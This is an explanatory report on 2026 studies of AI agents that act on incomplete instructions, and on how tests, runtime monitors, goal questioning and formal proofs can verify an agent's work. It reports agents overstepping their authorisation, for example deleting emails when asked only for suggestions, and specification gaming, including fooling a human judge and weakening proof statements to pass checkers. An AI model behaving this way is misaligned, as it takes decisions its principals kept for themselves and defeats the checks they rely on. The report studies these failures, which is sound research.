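These ratings are only predictions. In one task, the agent has to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then create a payroll spreadsheet. The incomplete version leaves out the calculation but still names both files and a column called "Total Earnings", so an agent might well infer what to do. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each version several times and sorted the versions by the results:

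- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: at least one attempt succeeds, but the attempts end differently.
- Benign: every attempt succeeds.
- New task: every attempt reaches the same result, which fails the original test but does what the shortened instruction asks. "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a new task if it loses the ages.

The researchers discarded the new tasks and kept 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign versions. The labels depend partly on the agent. On the outcome-critical code repairs, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without help, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

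On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded every time with complete instructions, 60.5% of the time with one item removed, and 38.7% of the time with two removed. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it succeeded 73.7% of the time with one item removed and 80.6% with two. The higher rate with two items removed may be due to chance, because the two groups contained different tasks, 38 with one item removed and 62 with two.

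The falls don't measure the harm of a typical omission, because Pu and colleagues selected tasks that the models could do and deliberately made half of the incomplete tool-use tasks outcome-critical. But their scoring was generous, because a task counted as a success if any of three attempts succeeded. An agent that chose between two readings by coin toss would pass 87.5% of the time ($1-0.5^3$), whereas the records agent gets only one attempt.

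### Four kinds of missing information

Pu and colleagues sort the missing information into four kinds. The manager's instruction has gaps of every kind:

| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | In the manager's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | Whether "clean up" means delete, archive or merge |
| Constraint | Limits, thresholds or methods | How old "old" is, and whether to keep records with open refund claims |
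| Input | Which data, file or system to use | Whether to work on the live database or a copy |
| Context | Background, jargon or unwritten rules | That the code RC marks a refund claim |

On the tool-use tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 42% of instructions that lacked part of the goal, 37% that lacked a constraint and 41% that lacked an input. Asking questions raised these figures to between 73% and 84%. With or without questions, it succeeded on 92% of instructions that lacked context, but there were only 12 such instructions.

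The ranking of omissions by damage changed with the type of work. In code repair, missing goals did the most damage for all four models tested, while in the office tasks, missing constraints did the least damage for all five. A general rule such as "always state the goal" would therefore protect the manager poorly, because the manager's most damaging omission is a constraint.

In a trial on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash failed more often when a detail was vague than when it was missing. It succeeded on 29.6% of instructions when an item was deleted and 19.2% when a vague phrase replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice that something is missing, but a phrase like "an appropriate color" leads it to make a confident assumption.

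### Whether agents ask

In *LHAW*, agents that could ask questions were told that they could and that the task might be missing critical information. How often they asked still varied widely. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of runs, and its success rate rose by 32 points. Opus 4.5 asked in 73% of runs and gained 31 points, with about half as many questions per run. In code repair, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question.

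Agents can take the user's time into account. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was there waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. With fewer than half as many questions, the gain in its average score for partial progress was about a third smaller, falling from 25.6 to 16.7 points.

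An instruction can also look complete until the work begins, as the manager's did until the agent met its first refund claim. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps of this kind. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it saw only the task description.

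The researchers score questions on two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a gap. Ask-F1 combines them:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

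| Model | Database tasks: told everything | Database tasks: had to ask | Coding tasks: told everything | Coding tasks: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The scoring makes these falls look like a near-total failure to ask, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to what Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks. The coding results are worse even after allowing for the scoring, since no model resolved more than 37% of the gaps.

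GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of the gaps in the database tasks, and Trinh and colleagues report that the GPT models started work without identifying what was missing. Pu and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions. The models and tasks differ, but the note about missing information in *LHAW* may also explain part of the contrast. How readily a model asks questions therefore seems to depend a good deal on its set-up.

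Training can also improve how agents ask for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards based on Ask-F1. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and database tasks. An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked a question before answering for 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it chose correctly between asking and answering 84% of the time.

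Newer models do well when told to ask questions before starting work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent had to question a simulated client before writing any code and could ask nothing afterwards. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without asking, 49% after asking and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Asking therefore closed about 62% of the gap between working without asking and having the full requirements. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking.

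In *SWE-Clar*, agents sometimes misunderstood what the client told them. Across the nine models tested, they gave wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. The paper doesn't test whether agents notice gaps unprompted, because the instructions require them to look for gaps.

### When an answer comes too late

An agent gains little from an answer if it asks only after deleting the refund claims. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a run. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*, prevented the agents from asking questions, and sent them the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions that a fully informed agent needed for that task.

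They expected the answer's worth to fall as the agent committed itself:

$$\text{VoI}_d(t) \le \text{VoI}_d(0)\,\big(1-C_d(t)\big)$$

$\text{VoI}_d(t)$ is the value of learning a missing item of kind $d$ at time $t$, and $C_d(t)$ is the fraction of the actions so far that depended on it. If 30 of the agent's first 100 actions depended on the missing item, at most 70% of the original value remains. The formula is rough. Taken literally, it makes an answer worthless if the agent's only action so far depended on the missing item, even though the agent could start again.

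The percentages below again count a success in any of three attempts:

| Task and missing item | Complete from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool use, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
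| Code repair, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

In the tool-use tasks, an early message about the goal helped almost as much as a complete instruction, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. The usefulness of information about inputs declined more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some inputs by exploring. There were too few cases of missing context to show a trend. Missing constraints made no difference in the tool-use tasks, since agents succeeded only 12% of the time even with complete instructions.

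Gulati and colleagues' figures don't generally support the claim in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. In code repair, an answer 90% of the way through was still much better than none for all three kinds of answer in the table. In the tool-use tasks, a late answer about the goal made almost no difference, and only a very late answer about an input seemed to do harm.

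The fast decline for goals is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 18 combinations of task and model. The drop from 78% to 50% is a difference of five successes. The tool-use tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of a run was usually just the first action. But for the records agent, 10% of the run could be 2,000 deletions, including about 40 records with open claims.

In a separate test of 300 office sessions, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Pu and colleagues had earlier given these models tasks from the same office set, but warned them that information might be missing. In that study, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%.

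A records agent that worked at a steady pace and asked at the halfway point would already have deleted about 200 of the 400 claims. But the test can't show how much the late questions hurt, because even fully informed agents rarely succeeded at the office tasks. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier.

### Vague targets, vague intentions and the size of the damage

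Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested which kinds of vagueness in an instruction are dangerous, which removing text alone doesn't show. They used 69 server administration jobs, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of each. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and whether they placed the work on a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread. For each job, the files, tools and correct action stayed the same.

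The agents ran without asking for approval. They changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 27 to 46% of all runs, depending on the model and software. Among only the runs in which they acted, the share was 56 to 68%.

A vague target reduced accuracy the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did exactly the right thing fell from 67.9% when the target was fully named to 8.6% when the reference was vaguest, such as "the old one". The share fell less, from 50.9% to 29.4%, between the clearest and vaguest statements of the action. An agent that knows which branch the user means can often work out what to do with it. If several branches fit the description, even a sensible guess will usually be wrong, so the agent is wrong to act before asking which one the user means.

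Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the rate didn't rise steadily as the action became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 63% of runs when the action was at the second-vaguest level and in 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means, while a request like "sort this out" offers no such list.

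Agents acted almost as often when they could do more damage, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems and 65.5% on contained ones. Under the rule for when asking is worthwhile, an agent should be more willing to ask when the possible loss is larger and less willing when the user is busier. Sonnet 4.5 adjusted to the busy user in *LHAW*, but the agents here barely adjusted to the larger loss. The test may understate their caution, since it used only two levels of danger and signalled them only through the wording of the instruction.

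The type of system mattered more than the warning. Agents went beyond the job's scope in 60% of runs that involved deployment and network traffic, and in 77% of those that involved infrastructure and monitoring, though only a few jobs were of the latter type. For other types of work, the rate was 14 to 38%. A change to a shared setting can affect many services even when the agent has identified the right one.

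How often the same model asked for clarification also depended on its harness, the program that runs it as an agent, gives it tools and returns their results. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run without asking anything. Ji and colleagues think Codex may make asking a more obvious option, but they didn't test this. The model still mattered a great deal, since Haiku 4.5 asked often in both of its harnesses and DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked.

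### Working out goals that nobody stated

A principal may leave out a goal because they are wrong about what the agent will do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the current account, which leaves the customer overdrawn. If the chatbot knew how the customer expected it to pay, it could infer some of their unstated goals.

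Sikes and Sreedharan built 500 planning puzzles around this idea, with tasks such as stacking blocks and making deliveries. The language model received the stated goals, the true starting position, what the human believed the starting position to be, and the human's plan. It had to name every goal, including the unstated ones. For instance, a plan that includes calibrating a camera suggests that the human wants a photograph.

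Results varied greatly between types of puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, identified 75% of the hidden goals in puzzles about planetary rovers and identified the full set correctly in 56% of those puzzles. It identified the full set correctly in only 15% of the satellite puzzles.

No model asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about how agents behave at work, because the prompts only told the models to name the goals. The researchers then told the models to write questions, and another language model, playing the human, answered them. In the block puzzles, Gemma-4-26B got the whole hidden set of goals right 55% of the time, up from 18%. But in the rover puzzles, Qwen did slightly worse than before, at 52%.

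The simulated human's answers may explain both results. Sometimes they just listed the goals, which left the model nothing to infer, and at other times they included false statements. After asking questions, Qwen included goals the human didn't have in 36% of its own answers, compared with 11% before. An agent that invents goals may do unwanted work. These were fairly small open models, and stronger ones might do better on the same puzzles.

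### Going beyond what the principal allowed

An agent can finish a job correctly and still do things its principal never authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes the suggestions but also archives several conversations and deletes some promotional emails. The user loses nothing of value, but the agent has made a decision she had kept for herself.

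The researchers, mostly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, collected 44 real cases of this kind and expanded them into 286 test tasks. For each task, they defined what counted as completion and which actions exceeded the user's permission. The agent was technically able to take either the permitted route or the forbidden one. They ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses, totaling 6,864 runs.

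Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of all runs and 19.1% of completed runs. The overall rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning did not change the rate overall. A test that checked only whether the job was done would have missed most of these cases, and a test for direct harm would have missed more than a third.

Each task included some pressure to overstep. The instruction might be vague about how far to go, an old instruction might still seem to apply, or the permitted route might take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures like these and in 17.6% of runs with malicious text planted in the task. Developers may have trained agents more to resist planted commands than to resist convenient shortcuts.

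Zhang and colleagues drew every task from a known failure or a variation on one. Ordinary work contains fewer traps, so they go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. For the tasks they tested, however, their count of oversteps could be too low, since it covers only the forbidden actions they listed in advance.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easier to see. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas a hurried manager might approve one.

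Most of these runs provide little evidence about agents that override a clear limit. Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks so that nothing the agent saw stated the limits of its authority. An agent that deletes emails when asked for suggestions has misjudged a limit that most people would infer, but nobody told it not to delete anything. In the server tests, agents that acted changed the wrong thing in 9.6% of runs even when the instruction named the target exactly. Vagueness about the target can't explain those errors, although the action itself was sometimes unclear. None of these teams aimed to measure how often agents break an explicit limit.

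An agent that overlooks a gap in its instructions is hard to distinguish from one that notices the gap and guesses, because both act without asking. The agent's written reasoning might help if it mentions the doubt. In the exploration test in *HiL-Bench*, Opus 4.6 asked about far more gaps once it could see the database, so it probably hadn't noticed many of the gaps it didn't ask about without access.

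### What deleted text and simulated users leave out

Experiments like *LHAW* delete text from finished instructions, so the missing details are ones the writer had thought to include, such as a file name or a date range. This method will rarely produce a gap like the manager's refund claims, which were never in the text. The real cases collected by Zhang and colleagues are closer to that kind of gap, although people probably report dramatic failures more often than dull ones.

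When an experimenter deletes part of an agent's instructions, the missing information has one correct value. Trinh and colleagues required every gap in *HiL-Bench* to have a single, unambiguous resolution. This makes scoring fair but excludes questions on which the principal has no settled view, such as whether a returned parcel counts as a purchase.

Simulated users are also unusually good at answering. In *LHAW* the user has the complete instruction and a list of what is missing. In *SWE-Clar* a second model checks each reply before the agent sees it. Both users are always available and never tire of questions. But simulated users can also be less helpful than people. The one in *HiL-Bench* answers "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't match a listed gap, however sensible, while the same question might prompt a colleague to mention something else useful.

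Many of the exact figures are probably out of date, because the experiments on removed text and timing used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the server tests used models that were small even for their time. The results from October 2026 are a better guide to current agents. They suggest that agents now benefit greatly from asking questions when told to, and that recent models still overstep limits nobody has stated. No one has repeated the timing study or the test of possible damage on these newer models.

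All the runs were short compared with a mission that lasts for hours. Zhang and colleagues stopped theirs after five minutes or 35 turns. The records agent could run for days, so it would have more chances to discover a gap in its instructions, and more records would already be gone when it did. The manager it asks would also, unlike the simulated users, have no list of what the instruction left out.

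## How tests, monitors and proofs show whether an agent acted correctly

On Friday the records agent reports that the job is complete, and the manager has to decide whether to believe it. The manager can test the result, watch the agent work, question it about its priorities, ask for a proof or read its reasoning. Most of these methods help with verification because they compare the agent's behaviour with something a person wrote down. Few of them help with omissions like the one that made the refund claims disappear.

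### Testing the result

The obvious test, counting the old records still in the database, returns zero whether or not the agent deleted 400 open refund claims.

Specification gaming exploits this weakness. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review of around 60 known cases, describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing a block is hard, so the agent flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. A test that measured the same height would have passed the agent.

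The designers could also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious to anyone who has seen the flipped block. But the hackability theorem implies that a simplified score will almost always rank some pair of behaviours in the wrong order. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss, so a test that worked for an earlier agent may not work for a more capable one.

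Some of the clearest recent measurements come from translation into formal languages, where researchers can compare a simple automatic test of whether the file compiles with a stricter test of whether it means the same as the original. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile but translated only 60.5% faithfully. If both figures are shares of the same set, about a third of the statements that compiled meant something else. When language models wrote formal descriptions of real software systems, they scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When Claude was asked to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the appendix of the research paper behind the method. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.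 Claude may have made an honest mistake rather than gamed the checks, but the test result would be the same either way.

Human review catches some of these failures. Raters who watched the high-scoring humanoid robots described earlier judged all nine unnatural. Language models are cheaper reviewers, but in another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, they missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by language models. People can also be fooled. In one case in *Specification gaming*, an agent learned to hold a robot hand between the camera and an object so that the person judging it thought it had grasped the object.

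The manager could also check what the agent changed outside the task. A list of every table in the database, with row counts before and after, might show that 400 refund claims no longer had matching customer records. The manager would not need to think of refund claims beforehand, but would need to notice that line and question it. This is one of the few outcome checks that can show that the instruction itself left something out, though a check on Friday would be too late to save the claims.

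### Repeating the trial

One clean run shows little, so the manager might try the agent many times on copies of the database. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

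For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or 100 failures in 10,000 uses. The 95% means that an agent that fails more than 1% of the time would produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

Ruling out rare failures this way takes many runs. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 missions, the manager would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run takes an hour, that is more than three years of computing, although many copies could run at once.

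The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the manager checks the agent's decisions on 300 randomly chosen records and finds no mistakes, which gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate at 95% confidence. If 2% of records have open refund claims, the sample contains about six of them. If the agent makes mistakes only on such records, the test amounts to six trials, and six clean results are compatible with mishandling up to 39% of claims ($1-0.05^{1/6}$). That is still less than 1% of all records. But if a product recall raises claims to 10% of records, the same agent could get up to 3.9% of all records wrong, almost four times the old bound.

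The runs must also be independent. Running the agent ten times on each of 30 databases gives 300 results, but if the agent always does the same thing with the same database, only 30 of them are independent, and the bound is about 10%. If the manager corrects the instruction after a failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different instruction. The count should also start again when the supplier updates the model.

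Finally, test runs reveal only the failures that somebody notices. If the manager spots only half of them, the failure rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 apparently clean runs. A manager who has never thought of refund claims may miss every failure involving them. More runs won't help then, because they make verification more precise without correcting the standard the manager uses to judge each run.

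### Watching a run as it unfolds

Testing the agent's result reveals a lost refund claim only after the loss. A runtime monitor is a program that checks requirements while the agent works. It reads events in order and records whether the run so far has confirmed each requirement, broken it or left it open.

For "no deletion until a backup exists", the monitor starts undecided. If it sees a backup, the requirement is met whatever happens afterwards. If it sees a deletion first, the requirement is broken for good. Any other event leaves the matter open. The three requirements from the start of the report would develop like this:

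| Event | Never delete an open claim | No deletion until a backup | Eventually no old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the claims file | Open | Open | Open |
| Agent makes a backup | Open | Confirmed | Open |
| Agent deletes an ordinary record | Open | Confirmed | Open |
| Agent deletes a record with an open claim | Broken | Confirmed | Open |
| Agent deletes the last old record | Broken | Confirmed | Confirmed |

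The monitor can confirm that $\varphi$ eventually holds, written $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$, but can't refute it while the run continues. Tumova and colleagues define formulas over endless runs, so $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ is false only if $\varphi$ fails at every moment from now on. The monitor has seen only a finite number of moments, and $\varphi$ might hold at the next one. For example, if an agent has deleted nothing for a month, the monitor still can't rule out that it will delete everything tomorrow.

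"Always $\varphi$", written $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$, means the same as $\neg\mathbf{F}\,\neg\varphi$, or "$\varphi$ never fails". *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) uses the example of traffic lights that must never show more than one green at a time. Two green lights at once would refute this, but years of safe operation wouldn't confirm it.

A monitor may never settle a requirement that combines "always" and "eventually". An example is "whenever a refund claim arrives, eventually tell the manager", or $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{claim} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{told})$. The monitor can't confirm a breach, because the agent may still report a waiting claim, and it can't rule one out, because a later claim may go unreported forever. If the agent must instead report each claim within 24 hours, the monitor can detect a breach as soon as that time runs out. If the mission has an end,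 the monitor can settle every requirement then, because any "eventually" still open has failed and any "always" still open has held.

A monitor can also warn that an agent is close to breaking a requirement if the requirement involves a quantity. Suppose the agent may never make more than 500 deletions without a new backup. Signal temporal logic gives each moment a margin, here 500 minus the number of deletions since the last backup, and scores an "always" requirement by the smallest margin so far. If the count reaches 120, 340 and 480 before three successive backups, the margin falls to 380, 160 and 20. The agent has followed the rule, but the manager might want to know that it came within 20 deletions of the limit.

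A monitor between an agent and a database can block a forbidden deletion instead of just recording it, so the ban holds even if the agent misjudges or ignores it. This works for things the agent must never do, but blocking actions can't make the agent finish its job.

A monitor's verdicts depend on how it turns raw events into statements such as "this deletion affects an open claim". If one region records its claims in a free-text field, the monitor will treat deletions there as ordinary. Tumova and colleagues mention that one common way to describe a run is to sample it at regular intervals, but a monitor that checks a robot's position every minute could miss a 20-second trip outside its permitted area.

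A monitor checks only the requirements it is given. Wayne makes the same point about formal checking in general: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

### Questioning the agent about its goal

If the manager knew what goal the agent was pursuing, it might not be necessary to test every situation. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a kind of driving test for this, a small set of questions that separates agents with the right goal from agents with the wrong one. They define a policy $\pi'$ as $\epsilon$-aligned with a person's reward function $R$ if, from every state $s$, it loses at most $\epsilon$ compared with the best possible policy:

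$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon.$$

The simplest version of the test assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent picks whatever maximises its own weighted sum. Each answer then restricts the agent's weights. If the agent prefers run B to run A, and $\Phi$ is the list of (discounted) feature totals for a run, its weights $w'$ satisfy

$${w'}^{\top}\big(\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)\big) > 0.$$

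In the first example of a reward function for the records agent, checking for refund claims was worthwhile only if the penalty for losing one was more than about 25 times the reward for a deletion. A manager who doesn't know an agent's weights can ask it two questions about its preferences. The first is whether it would rather delete one ordinary record or none. If it prefers the deletion, it places some value on deletions. The second is whether it would rather delete 25 ordinary records and lose one claim, or leave everything alone. If it prefers to leave everything alone, its penalty is more than 25 times its reward. An agent that gives both of these answers will check for claims, as long as it really maximises a sum of these rewards and penalties.

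The two questions don't reveal the exact penalty, but the agent would do the same thing in this job whether it was 30 or 3,000 times the reward. Testing a goal can therefore take far fewer questions than learning one. Brown and colleagues also need only two questions in a small grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water. One shows that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more ground, and the other that it would rather cross ground than water.

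The answers must show strict preferences, because an agent whose weights are all zero is indifferent between every pair of runs. Anything that agent does, including deleting every claim, counts as maximising its reward.

Brown and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulator, where the tester may not be able to write down a reward function. A program first learned the tester's values from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, then chose questions for the car. With simulated testers, the best tests classified every car correctly, and one needed only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. In a small pilot with comparisons from real people, accuracy fell to 72%. A pass is much less reassuring at 72% accuracy, particularly because the figure doesn't separate bad cars that passed from good ones that failed.

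A tester who can see only which action an agent takes in each situation cannot verify the agent exactly, because the agent may choose its actions partly at random. It may act correctly in one test and differently when the same situation comes up again. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which situations to test. The most accurate picked whole routes that would teach a learner the most about the reward. Another tested every situation where a wrong action would have serious consequences, and many of its tests were redundant.

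The method assumes that the agent maximises a stable reward, which lets the tester predict behaviour in new situations from a handful of answers. This is the hardest assumption to accept for agents built on language models. A language model might say it would never give up a refund claim for 25 deletions, then give one up halfway through a long list, because the answer and the deletion came from different contexts. The method also requires the agent and tester to share a list of features. Brown and colleagues think robots could learn to notice when a person's input doesn't fit the robots' features and ask about what is missing. But if "open refund claim" isn't among the tester's features either, none of the test questions will mention it.

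In principle, the test addresses both gaps at once because it compares the agent's goal directly with the person's values, without a written instruction in between. But the tester still has to express those values in the questions, and can leave things out there too.

### Proving a property for every input

A proof can cover cases that nobody will test. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs had historically taken experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this work took a few weeks.

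The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof checker Rocq verified them. Testing could only ever cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

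The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. No one will read that much, and no one has to, because a small program checks the proof. People need to trust only that checker and the definitions that the proof starts from. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had forecast that AI would make verification cheap because the checker will reject any nonsense a language model writes, and the model then has to try again.

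The work also exposed hundreds of errors, some serious, that years of fuzz testing had missed. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude had to repair some programs before it could prove anything about them, because a program that crashes has no valid proof.

Proofs of this kind apply to the software around an agent more easily than to the agent's own decisions. The manager's company could prove that its deletion tool never removes a record with an open claim, whatever command the tool receives. An agent that misunderstood its instructions could not then do this damage. Like a monitor, the proof would depend on how the software recognises an open claim.

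A proof also applies only to what it covers. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean. The main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In about 106 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. But nobody had proved anything about the part that opens archives, and the agent found that a 156-byte file with a false size in its header could crash it. A false size also caused a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, which every proof about a Lean program assumes works.

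By the rule of three, this program's failure rate would be below about one in 35 million, but only for inputs like those in the test. An attacker can choose other inputs and needs only one file that makes the program fail. That is a good reason to want a proof and to check exactly which parts of the program it covers.

### Choosing what to prove

"It never crashes" was a convenient property to test in the 123 libraries because almost any program should have it and the existing fuzz tests already checked for it. The rules that matter to a particular business don't have these advantages. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. Deleting refund claims is a fault of this kind because the database still works but the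 company can't answer its customers.

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the main difficulty is deciding what to prove. A proof checker can't establish that the formal model matches the real program, or that the theorem expresses what people want. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test set by Cornish and colleagues, in which a program had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct value is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The program's translation made $x a whole number, but no whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$. An "if … then" statement with an impossible condition is always true, so the false claim became provable.

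A valid proof can be worthless if it proves the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. That would be specification gaming, because the agent would pass the proof checker without proving what was intended.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how little verification may prove about a program. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer can state what a function's result must satisfy, and a verifier tries to prove that it does. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the only stated requirement is that the result be at least zero. The verifier would then certify a function that always returns 0, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

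Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at simple programming tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% stated no requirement on the result, and only 1.9% referred to a requirement from a separate specification. The share referring to a separate specification was 2.3% and 2.7% on two other sets of tasks. They blame the way people report such results, not the method, which was not meant to prove that its programs give the right answers. Some of the other proofs may still be meaningful, since a program can state a sensible requirement without referring to a separate specification. But a reader who saw only "99.1% verified" would probably assume far more than the proofs established.

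Their own system rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed tests withheld from the system. Weak specifications probably explain many of these failures, although faults elsewhere, such as in the translation from Dafny into the final programming language, could cause some. These tests covered far fewer inputs than the proofs but revealed problems the proofs couldn't, because someone had written the expected answers separately from the specification.

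Separate examples can test a specification before there is a program. Vempaty and colleagues describe a method that turns the stated requirement into a small program and runs it on results known to be right and results known to be wrong. A good requirement accepts the right results and rejects the wrong ones. "At least zero" fails because it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. The manager could do something similar without formal logic by making a few copies of the database, corrupting each in a different way and checking whether the acceptance test rejects them.

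This is probably easier than reading the formula, since people in the capture-the-flag experiments often approved faulty rules. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of each case to try, such as spoiling a copy by deleting the refund claims. Language models may help to suggest such cases, but the agents that reviewed software proposals missed most of the omissions that experts had found. Proofs have become much easier to produce, but there is no sign yet of a similar improvement in deciding what to prove.

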